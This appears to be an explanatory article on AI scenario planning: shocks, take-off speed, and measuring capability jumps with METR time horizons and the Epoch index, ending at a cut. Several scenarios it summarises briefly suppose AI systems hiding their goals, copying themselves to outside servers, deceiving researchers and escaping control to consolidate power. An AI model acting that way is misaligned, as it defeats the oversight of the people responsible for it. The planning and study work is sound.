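# Sudden crises and rapid capability jumps in AI scenario analysis

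## Basic ideas about scenarios, shocks and take-off

Scenario analysis is a method of planning for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write several coherent accounts of how events might go, called scenarios, and check how a plan would fare in each. The oil company Shell does this for energy, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does it for the climate, and since the early 2020s governments and research groups have done it for artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the AI work deals with gradual changes, such as how many firms adopt AI and what happens to jobs. Other work deals with abrupt events, such as AI systems suddenly becoming far more able than anyone had planned for, a serious accident or attack, or the theft of a powerful model. Abrupt events are hard to plan for because they change the situation faster than ministries and companies usually revise their plans.

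### Scenarios, forecasts and drivers

A scenario is a description of one way things could go, detailed enough for planners to ask what they would do if it came true. Unlike a forecast, it is not a prediction of what will happen or an estimate of how probable it is. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios and does not estimate how likely any of them is. It distinguishes risk, which more data can narrow, from deep uncertainty, in which nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes, and treats the future of AI as deeply uncertain.

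The record of AI forecasting supports that caution. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not give even odds of the full automation of labour until 2116. Part of the gap reflects the time employers would need to install machines after engineers had built them, but a 69-year difference suggests that the wording of the questions also affected the answers. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, adds that forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, and many questions about advanced AI have no such precedents.

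Many AI forecasters extend a trend, but extrapolation assumes continuity, as Sarma and colleagues note. A planner who relies on it alone leaves out abrupt changes such as breakthroughs and plateaus.

Forecasts are still useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend using them to help structure scenarios, as in defence planning, where a war over Taiwan calls for thorough preparation even from people who think it unlikely, because its consequences would be so great. Planners also need probabilities when choosing a strategy. Convergence Analysis expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners must judge which group of scenarios is more likely.

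Some scenario writers produce a single story instead of a set. CFG, a European think tank, contrasts the families of scenarios from Shell and the climate panel with Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", a detailed story from 2021 and a forerunner of his better-known AI 2027. The writer of a single story has to explain how each event leads to the next, while a set makes it harder to mistake one story for the future.

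Scenarios are built from drivers, the factors that determine which future comes about, such as how quickly AI improves, how many companies can build the best systems, and whether governments cooperate. A critical uncertainty is a driver that is both highly important and highly uncertain. The Government Office for Science, for example, expects AI to keep improving in all of its scenarios, so the pace of improvement distinguishes one future from another, while improvement itself, though important, does not. Convergence Analysis, which calls drivers "strategic parameters", also observes that one actor may be able to influence a driver that another has to accept. A large state can negotiate international safety standards, for instance, while a small company has to take them as they are. At its simplest, a scenario specifies an outcome for each driver, such as human-level AI in about five years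 combined with safety techniques that turn out to be hard.

### Shocks

Most drivers change gradually, and institutions respond with annual reviews, consultations and new laws. A shock is an abrupt event that changes the world's course faster than institutions normally adjust, and it can move the world from one scenario in a set to another.

Whether an event counts as a shock therefore depends partly on who has to respond. The International AI Safety Report, a yearly expert review of the field, appeared in January 2025. Sarma and colleagues write that two updates had to follow that autumn because capabilities had advanced too fast for the yearly cycle. Falling behind in this way is a nuisance for a review, but it could keep an agency from stopping a dangerous system in time.

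Three kinds of shock matter most in AI scenarios. One is a capability jump, which is a gain in what AI systems can do that is much larger than the earlier trend implied for that date. A new model can be far better than its predecessor without being a capability jump, if the improvement is in line with the trend.

A serious incident is an event in which an AI system, or somebody using one, causes or nearly causes grave harm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Convergence Analysis says an accident might also help by serving as a warning shot, meaning an incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act.

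In a security failure, someone obtains a model or its secrets without authorization. The main target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission and try to remove its safeguards. Knowledge of how to train such models is also valuable. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described the redactions as removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

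One kind of shock can set off another. Suppose that a company's new model can do most of the work of its research staff, a year before anybody expected it. The company had designed its security for a less valuable model, and a foreign intelligence service steals the weights. The service removes the safeguards and uses the model to attack a rival's power grid, and the attack spreads well beyond its target. Because the jump made the theft worthwhile and the theft made the attack possible, a planner who estimated the three likelihoods separately and multiplied them would get far too low a likelihood for the whole sequence.

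### Take-off

The most dramatic change that scenario writers consider is take-off, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In a 1965 paper, quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more probable than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century (collected remarks, organism.earth). He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.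 Yudkowsky's extract omits this condition, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it.

Good's predicted date was wrong, and many later writers have disputed his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky, who defends the idea of an explosion, argues that the outcome depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. If each improvement leads to a smaller one, the process gradually stops. If each leads to a slightly larger one, the result is compound growth like that of the world economy, which would speed up gradually as AI took over more of the work. Something like an explosion follows only if each improvement quickly leads to a much larger one.

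Writers also disagree about how to time a take-off. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds people in virtually every domain. He called a take-off slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic output instead, calling a take-off slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Sarma and colleagues point out that the two definitions can give different results when capabilities advance quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. The delay before deployment may be long. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show the productivity gains of electricity, although software spreads much faster than dynamos did. From here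 on, a fast take-off means one that lasts about a year or less, so a six-month take-off counts as fast, though Bostrom would have called it moderate.

The speed of progress is different from its continuity, though people often confuse the two. Progress is continuous if it follows a single trend, however steep. A discontinuity is a break in the trend, either a sudden step in ability or a sudden change in the rate of improvement. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates the difference with world output over the past 10,000 years. On a scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks like a sudden break, yet the whole series fits one hyperbolic curve. In the simplest growth of this type, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If AI ability doubled in twelve months, then in six, then in three, it would grow without limit as the end of the second year approached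 (12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months), with no break in the curve before then. Some physical limit would intervene in practice, but the example shows how fast continuous progress can be. Progress can also be discontinuous without being fast over a decade, if it makes one large step and then returns to its earlier slow rate.

Some technologies have developed gradually and others abruptly. Early guns were in several ways worse than crossbows and improved over centuries through many small inventions. The essay suggests that powered flight arrived abruptly largely because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly because a fission chain reaction does not occur until several breakthroughs are in place together. The essay treats gradual progress as the default for a new technology unless there are specific reasons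 to expect otherwise. Scarce effort is a poor reason to expect a jump in AI, which attracts enormous investment. That leaves the possibility that intelligence, like fission, has a threshold.

If Good's argument is sound, improvement will be very rapid once machines surpass people at research. But AI that helps researchers a little comes before AI that helps them a great deal, so the acceleration may start earlier and build up smoothly. A discontinuity would require self-improvement to begin abruptly at a particular level of ability. Good's argument does not establish such a threshold, so the claim that one exists needs its own evidence.

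The speed of a take-off determines how much time planners have to respond, while its continuity affects whether weaker versions of a danger appear first, so that people can learn from them. A fast, continuous take-off would bring warnings but leave very little time to act on them. It could also produce a capability jump without any discontinuity, because smoothly accelerating progress soon exceeds forecasts that extend the older, slower trend.

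### Two measures of capability

To recognise a jump in capability, an analyst needs a measure that stays meaningful for years. Ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, stop being useful because the best models soon score close to the maximum and can no longer be distinguished by their scores.

METR measures AI capability by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, explains the calculation. Researchers time human experts on tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the time people need, and find the task length at which that chance is 50%. The result is in hours of human work, not hours the model runs. It does not imply that the model can replace a person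 for that long, because the model fails on half of such tasks and the tasks are mostly software.

The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can reflect a large or small gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Quick doublings over a range where difficulty hardly rises should not be read as leaps in ability.

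The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. When several models have taken the same two benchmarks, their results show which benchmark is harder, and enough of these overlaps make it possible to place old and new models on one scale. The units are arbitrary, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A score of 140 has no meaning by itself, but Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert a score into the expected result on each benchmark.

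### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI now does a growing share of the research that improves AI, which is the main reason planners treat abrupt change as a practical matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to this research and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Models still lag in judgment. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according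 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that an intelligence explosion afterwards is still "far from inevitable". Governments cannot wait for that question to be settled, because if the short forecasts are right, they must do most of their preparation before the evidence is complete. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which grew out of a 2025 exercise with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office, therefore urges governments to start on the most challenging scenarios immediately.

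### The order of work

A planner who follows that advice first builds abrupt events into a set of scenarios, and then needs a way to tell from the data whether a capability jump has occurred. Next, the planner considers models of take-off speed and the arguments for and against a fast take-off, because the speed determines how much time to assume for every later step. Incidents and thefts need separate models because they have different causes and require different repairs. Political reactions follow from all of these and change which measures are possible. Governments and developers can then choose what to prepare, and test their choices in exercises and against what actually happens.

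## Building abrupt events into a set of scenarios

Most scenario sets describe lasting conditions, such as how able AI systems are in 2030 and who controls them. A shock is awkward to fit in because it happens in a particular week and forces somebody to act. Some writers describe only the world after the shock. Others vary the speed of progress, tell a story with dated events, or ask experts to rate an abrupt change alongside other drivers. This choice determines whether a planner can use the set to rehearse a decision or only to see how a policy would fare in the end.

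### End states on axes

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) prepared the British government's first set of scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The team grouped 27 uncertainties into five critical ones: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use, and global cooperation. For each, they wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The outcomes for capability, for example, were gradually better systems that people supervise and an early general AI that improves itself and sets its own goals. Choosing one outcome for each uncertainty gives 32 combinations.

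To shorten the list, the team used morphological analysis, a method for problems that have many parts and can't be reduced to equations. The analyst lists the possible states of each part and then asks, pair by pair, which states could exist together. This is easier than judging 32 whole worlds. If the experts decided, for example, that an early general AI could not coexist with close global cooperation, they would eliminate all 8 combinations containing that pair, because the other three uncertainties each have two possible outcomes (2 × 2 × 2). In the real exercise, the checks left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

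The vote shaped the final set as much as the pair checks did. The experts thought that slow progress fit best with open access, because open-source developers would catch up with the large companies, and that rapid progress fit best with tight control. Yet one of the five winning scenarios, AI Disappoints, has the lowest score on both capability and access, and another, Unpredictable Advanced AI, has the highest score on both. The pair checks removed only combinations that seemed barely possible, and the voters then preferred variety, so the number of alarming futures in such a set does not show how probable they are.

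For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, so that widespread use of AI in a scenario would not imply a particular effect on employment. It moved constraints such as shortages of chips and data into capability. It also rewrote every scenario and added a more balanced one, Augmented Growth. Each uncertainty has a score from 1 to 5. The ends of the scale are plausible extremes for 2030, so even a 1 on capability means systems well beyond those of 2026. Progress slows in two of the scenarios, continues in two, and accelerates sharply in one, called Take-Off.

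| Critical uncertainty | Take-Off score | Situation in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Distribution and model access | 2 | A US public-private partnership controls the leading systems, and the public is about six months behind |
| Security | 1 | The leading system hides its goals and runs critical systems |
| Adoption | 4 | Companies and states adopt AI fast, under pressure from rivals |
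| Labour displacement | 5 | Unemployment is above recession levels |
| Global cooperation | 1 | An AI arms race is as tense as the Cold War |

Scores like these help a ministry see consequences outside its own field, but they contain much less about how the world got there. In Take-Off, automated AI research sets off rapid improvement, and the new systems are in place from 2029. The scenario does not specify when the developer first noticed this, whom it told or how many months officials had. The closest thing to a warning is an undated leaked memo about the system trying to copy itself to an outside server, and nobody acts on it.

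GO-Science also left out any UK government response so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. This works reasonably well for slow developments but is harder to accept in a take-off, where a government's first reaction would be part of the events. GO-Science had already conceded in the original set of scenarios that a government doing nothing until 2030 was implausible.

Departments can adapt the set to their own needs, but leaving out scenarios may limit what they learn. The Department of Health and Social Care chose Take-Off and the two scenarios of continued progress. It assumed high capability because it wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI. Without a slow scenario, it could not find out which of its plans would waste money if progress faltered.

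### Wild cards

A planner can also keep a shock outside the main scenarios and test each one by adding the shock to it. Foresight practitioners call this kind of low-probability, high-impact event a wild card. The 2023 team listed several, including a superintelligence produced by an AI that repeatedly improves itself, which they considered possible by 2030 but not likely.

The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) argues for making more use of extreme scenarios. Planners commonly study trends, pick two major uncertainties and combine them into four possible worlds. That suits slow changes such as ageing populations, but trends give little warning of a shock. The article recommends imagining extreme cases instead, such as a solar flare that destroys satellite communications or a quantum computer that breaks today's encryption. Planners then ask what they would regret not having done, and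 keep the measures that make sense in several cases. The aim is to recover quickly from any shock, since the next one will probably be one that nobody listed.

Planning for general resilience works well for a hospital that has to stay open through any power cut or cyberattack. It works less well for the theft of a model, because no recovery plan can get the weights back. The useful measures have to be specific and in place before the theft. A "low probability" label can also become outdated. The 2023 team excluded self-improving superintelligence from its scenarios, but three years later the official set included something very close to it, called Take-Off.

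The 2026 edition comes with a separate exercise on shocks, in which officials consider a policy that unexpectedly fails, a trend that stops, or an event that nobody foresaw, and ask whether it would make another scenario more likely. For example, the big technology companies might fail to catch up with a competitor that gets ahead, contrary to the assumption that they always will. The world might then move towards a future in which one developer controls the best systems. In Slow Burn, the mildest scenario, the Government Office for Science also warns that years of slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a breakthrough in the 2030s.

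### Graded rates of progress

Abrupt change can also come from fast progress. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) described four paths: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD says the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. They score each path on nine abilities, from language to robotics, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2s and 3s. If progress continues, the scores for 2030 are 3s and 4s. If it accelerates, they are 5s on everything except physical manipulation and robotics, which reach 4.

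Each of the four paths also has a time horizon. On software tasks, a stall leaves the horizon at 4 hours in mid-2030, twice its starting level. Continued progress brings it to 24 days. Acceleration, with each doubling assumed to happen 10% faster than the one before, brings it to more than a month.

That 10% has a large effect. If a horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 256-fold in 56 months, through eight doublings. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, 15 doublings fit into the same period and the horizon grows more than 30,000-fold. As in the earlier example of shrinking doublings, the formula reaches infinity at a fixed date, here after 70 months (7 ÷ 0.1). The curve has no break before then, so no single day would prompt a phone call to an official.

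Rates are useful because anyone can compare them with data, and the data have already passed one of the paths. The paper came out in February 2026 and uses information up to October 2025. By February, METR had measured a software horizon of about 12 hours, a figure the Government Office for Science cites, while the stall path allows for 4 hours in 2030. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level, so a planner who uses this path should redraw it.

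Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their paths. The experts they interviewed mostly expected progress to slow or to continue, but accepted that a much wider range was plausible. The paths can also be joined together. For example, AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. A planner can likewise represent a capability jump as a switch from one curve to another. Such a switch may match Hobbs and colleagues' historical comparison for acceleration, DNA sequencing, better than their formula does. The cost of sequencing fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 because new methods replaced old ones, a less regular process than steps of 10%. Thefts and accidents are harder to represent on a capability curve, because the curve can show that one of them slowed research but not who was hurt or who now has the model.

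### Dated narratives with branch points

A dated narrative shows particular people facing particular decisions. AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company almost month by month. They wrote it in chronological order, asking after each period what would most plausibly come next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded drafts and started again. They drew on trend extrapolation, war games and comments from outside experts. After finishing a catastrophic ending, they added a more hopeful one. The two diverge in late 2027, when a committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI system that researchers suspect of deceiving them.

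Writing forwards exposes gaps that a table of scores can hide, because the writer has to explain who builds the data centre and who approves the next training run. But a long chain of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. If a story had ten steps, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, the whole story would have about a 35% chance. Readers tend to find a detailed story more convincing, even though the added detail makes it less likely.

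The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, combined narrative with morphological analysis. Its staff listed 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine, each expressed as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers, and the staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.

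The staff left futures out for very different reasons. One exclusion was almost purely a matter of logic, since the American lead over China cannot be less than a year if an American developer is a year ahead of every competitor. Another, based on a judgement about governments, ruled out an all-out race between the United States and China without automated AI research, which removed a quarter of the grid. The staff also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, cause no large-scale misuse. They thought these futures were less useful to policymakers, though not unlikely. The number of disasters in the finished set therefore mainly reflects what its writers wanted policymakers to think about.

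Two kinds of shock also fell outside the nine parameters. The staff defined a discontinuous take-off as a developer going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. They dropped it because they thought its main effect was a higher chance of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. But such a fast take-off would also leave governments almost no time to respond, whatever the system's goals. The staff also dropped security against theft because they saw it as a cause of other parameters. Such events can still appear in the stories, but the grid does not ensure that they do.

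Staff at the Centre for Future Generations sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups, a number chosen partly to avoid overwhelming readers. They drafted each story year by year and revised it with comments from 20 experts. The result, *The future of AI*, consists of five scenarios with two endings each. Two axes help readers compare the scenarios, the speed of progress and its concentration in few hands. The Centre did not define these axes precisely and placed the scenarios on them only approximately.

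The Plateau scenario uses a branch to place a capability jump inside a scenario of slow progress, where a planner might least expect one. By the end of 2026 progress has flattened, and early in 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, starts a last training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the run yields modest gains, AI shares collapse, and people spend the following years making good use of the systems they have. In the other, the run produces the jump, and four months later a competitor releases an open-weight model almost as good, with safeguards meant to survive tampering. In December 2027 a group of researchers breaks those safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking hits retailers and local governments.

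Because both endings share the same history, readers can see what follows from one event. However, the training run does not explain the whole difference between them. The hacking also depends on the competitor's decision to release its model and on governments that ignored the warnings. The competitor or the governments could have acted differently after the same jump.

The centre also included the effects of shocks in its estimates of the largest training run of each year. These estimates started from growth of 2.5 times a year in Plateau and 3.5 times in its take-off scenario, and were usually capped at AI 2027's projections. A major incident slows that growth in one scenario, and an invasion of Taiwan slows it in another. Growth speeds up when AI systems escape control, because they are trying to consolidate their power. The sizes of these effects are the centre's assumptions, but putting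 numbers on them makes it harder to write the later years of a scenario as if the shock had never happened.

Similar events in different sets of scenarios are weak evidence that those events are likely, because the sets share contributors. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were among the centre's 20 experts. Hobbs, who led the OECD paper, contributed to the centre's work and advised on the British scenarios.

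### Expert ratings of likelihood and impact

None of these sets ranks its futures by probability. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) had earlier tried to use experts' ratings to build the scenarios themselves. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, they warned that an abrupt capability jump could shift the balance of power or cause catastrophic failures, and they made the speed of transition one of 14 drivers. Across these drivers they defined 47 possible conditions, such as a fast take-off, an arms race or weak international governance. They collected 79 sets of ratings for likelihood but only 42 for impact, which may be because some participants found impact hard to judge.

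Participants gave a fast take-off the highest impact rating of all, 0.88 on a scale up to 1, and a likelihood rating of 0.45. They rated the likelihood of two kinds of moderate take-off at 0.55 each and of a slow one at 0.33. These four likelihood ratings cannot be probabilities, because they add up to 1.88 and the probabilities of four alternatives cannot add up to more than 1. Participants rated each condition separately, so the ratings can at most be used to rank the conditions.

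The same problem grows when Kilian and colleagues combine conditions. They score a pair by averaging its two ratings, so human-level general AI (0.51) and a competitive take-off (0.55) together get 0.53, even though every condition added to a story makes it less likely. If these ratings were probabilities, the chance of both could be no higher than 0.51, and would be about 0.28 if the two were independent.

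A clustering algorithm, which groups items with similar values, produced four scenarios from 1,120 such pairs. Three involve slow, moderate or widely distributed change. The fourth, Emergence, has a fast take-off outside the West during an arms race, and was rated less likely than the others but far more serious. Because the algorithm grouped conditions by score, high-impact conditions tended to end up together, whether or not one would cause another.

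The findings are now mainly of historical interest. Participants came from AI companies, universities, risk-analysis groups and online forums, and some reported only basic knowledge, so they do not represent AI researchers in general. They thought advanced general AI was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years, between about 2042 and 2062. The pattern of high impact with middling likelihood remains useful because it gives a reason to prepare for a fast take-off without expecting one.

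### One capability jump in four forms

Suppose that in March 2028 a developer finishes a model as capable as the trend had implied for March 2030. If time horizons double every seven months, the model's time horizon would be about eleven times longer than expected.

In a set of end states, the planner would raise the capability score for 2030 and work out the effects on jobs, security and relations between states. Because the jump would have happened two years earlier, this would leave out its first months. To cover them, the planner could treat the jump as a wild card, add it to Slow Burn and ask whether that world would turn into Take-Off.

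On a graph of AI capability over time, the jump is a vertical step, and the planner has to decide how the line continues after it. If the line returns to its old slope, AI stays two years ahead of the old trend. If the new model speeds up research, the line becomes steeper and the gap keeps growing. The two cases would look identical in March 2028, but governments would need different plans for them.

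A survey would produce two ratings for the event, perhaps 0.9 for impact and 0.4 for likelihood. A minister could decide from them that the event deserves a day of the department's time, but the ratings would not help anyone plan that day.

In a narrative, for example, the developer's researchers notice the jump in March, while the security team is still protecting the model the way it protected the previous one. Officials hear of the jump in May, and a competitor catches up in September. The story can branch in May, with the government asking for a delay in one version and learning of the launch from the newspapers in the other. The dates give planners a deadline to work with, though the writer has invented it. Planners can test how much their plan depends on the invented dates by moving the officials' discovery from May to August and checking whether the plan still works.

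## Measuring whether AI capabilities have jumped

Planners who include a capability jump in a scenario also need to recognise one in real data. A jump is a gain beyond the earlier trend, so analysts have to measure how far a new model lies above that trend. They usually express this distance as a length of time.

### Years of progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI, used this measure in a 2020 study of technological history. For each abrupt advance, Katja Grace and her colleagues estimated how many years the earlier trend would have taken to get as far. They examined nearly 40 trends, including the size of ships, the length of bridges and the power of explosives. Ten events equalled more than a century of earlier progress in at least one trend, among them the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. Another 53 events were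 smaller or less certain. The group chose many of the trends because someone suspected they contained a jump, so the study shows that large jumps happen but can't reliably show how often.

To apply the measure to time horizons, a planner counts the doublings between the old record and the new one and multiplies by the doubling time. For example, a new model with a time horizon four times the previous record is two doublings ahead of it. If horizons double every 7 months, that is 14 months of progress. If they double every 3.6 months, it is 7.2 months. Some of this progress was expected from the trend, so the planner then subtracts the time since the previous record. If that was three months, the model is 11 months ahead of the slower trend and about 4 months ahead of the faster one.

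METR's own measurements give two doubling times. METR (2026) reports 7 months for 2019 to 2025, using its original set of tasks, while Kinniment and colleagues found 3.6 months in November 2026. If a planner does not state which one is the baseline, the same data can therefore imply a jump twice or half as large.

AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, which is far too high a threshold for AI. With a doubling time of 7 months, a ten-year jump would lengthen the time horizon more than 140,000-fold in a single release. A more useful threshold is the time an institution needs to react. If a regulator takes a year to write a rule, a model that arrives a year early leaves it none of that time.

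### The acceleration of 2024

The best-documented break in the trend came in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, having them try many solutions and rewarding the ones that work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

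Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another consisted of two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third could bend once at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upwards by different amounts, the steepest being a hyperbola. (For time horizons the analysts used the logarithm, so that a straight line means steady doubling.)

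A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so the analysts tested each curve on data not used to fit it. They fitted the curve to models released up to a certain date, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. They also checked whether dropping a single model, or a block containing a tenth of the data, would change which curve performed best.

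Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. On these measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump above the others and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the upward curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. This matters for scenario writers because a pair of lines and a hyperbola that give similar values for 2025 can give very different forecasts for 2028.

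WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers have not trained for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. The speed-up may have been smaller in work that is harder to check.

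ECI scores can be used to estimate the size of the jump. Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 twelve weeks later. The old trend would have added about 1.4 points in that time. The remaining 5.3 points equal between ten and eleven months of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for o1-mini is 133.0 to 138.0, so the jump could have been as small as three months of progress or as large as thirteen.

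Even the date of the break depends on the method. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated the date from the data and found that growth in the best ECI score rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1-mini. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

### One company's trend or the whole industry's

The baseline also affects whether a developer has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic's policy sets one at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from her reading of METR's assessment of Anthropic that the company had already crossed this threshold.

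In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separated the ECI record by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this less dramatic reading, each company sped up once, rather than the frontier speeding up twice. Anthropic may have accelerated later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The policy's threshold depends on the cause of an acceleration as well as its speed, so this explanation would matter even if everyone agreed on the numbers.

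A single jump is also hard to distinguish from a lasting change of pace. In its assessment, METR argued against explaining Anthropic's recent scores by a jump alone. dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they fit a combination of the two quite well, with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Because only a few models came after the jump, several such combinations fit the data.

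### Time horizons in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows how large an ordinary surprise can be. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast from that time that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months after Opus 4.5. That is 1.3 doublings, which would take nine months if time horizons doubled every 7 months, so the model came about six and a half months early. If they doubled every 3.6 months, it was about two months early.

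Some of that gap may be measurement error. The upper end of METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the best estimate, so the older model's true horizon could have been nearly as long as the estimate for the new one. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain human times and for people who had tried a task and failed. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models alike cancels out in comparisons between them. The trend across many models is therefore much more certain than the figure for any one of them, and a claim that a particular model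 has jumped becomes more credible once results from its successors confirm it.

Kinniment and colleagues found that by November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Comparing this with February's figure of 12 hours is misleading because the tasks changed in between. It would imply a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice the 3.6 months that they report. METR had warned in January that its trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. An analyst who joins old and new results into one line can mistake a change in tasks for a slowdown or a jump in capabilities.

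Horizons on benchmark tasks are also much longer than horizons on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Part of the difference is that real work has to do more than pass a test. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests of one popular benchmark. A jump on METR's chart is a reason to check for a jump in real work, which may be much smaller.

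### The pretraining-loss record

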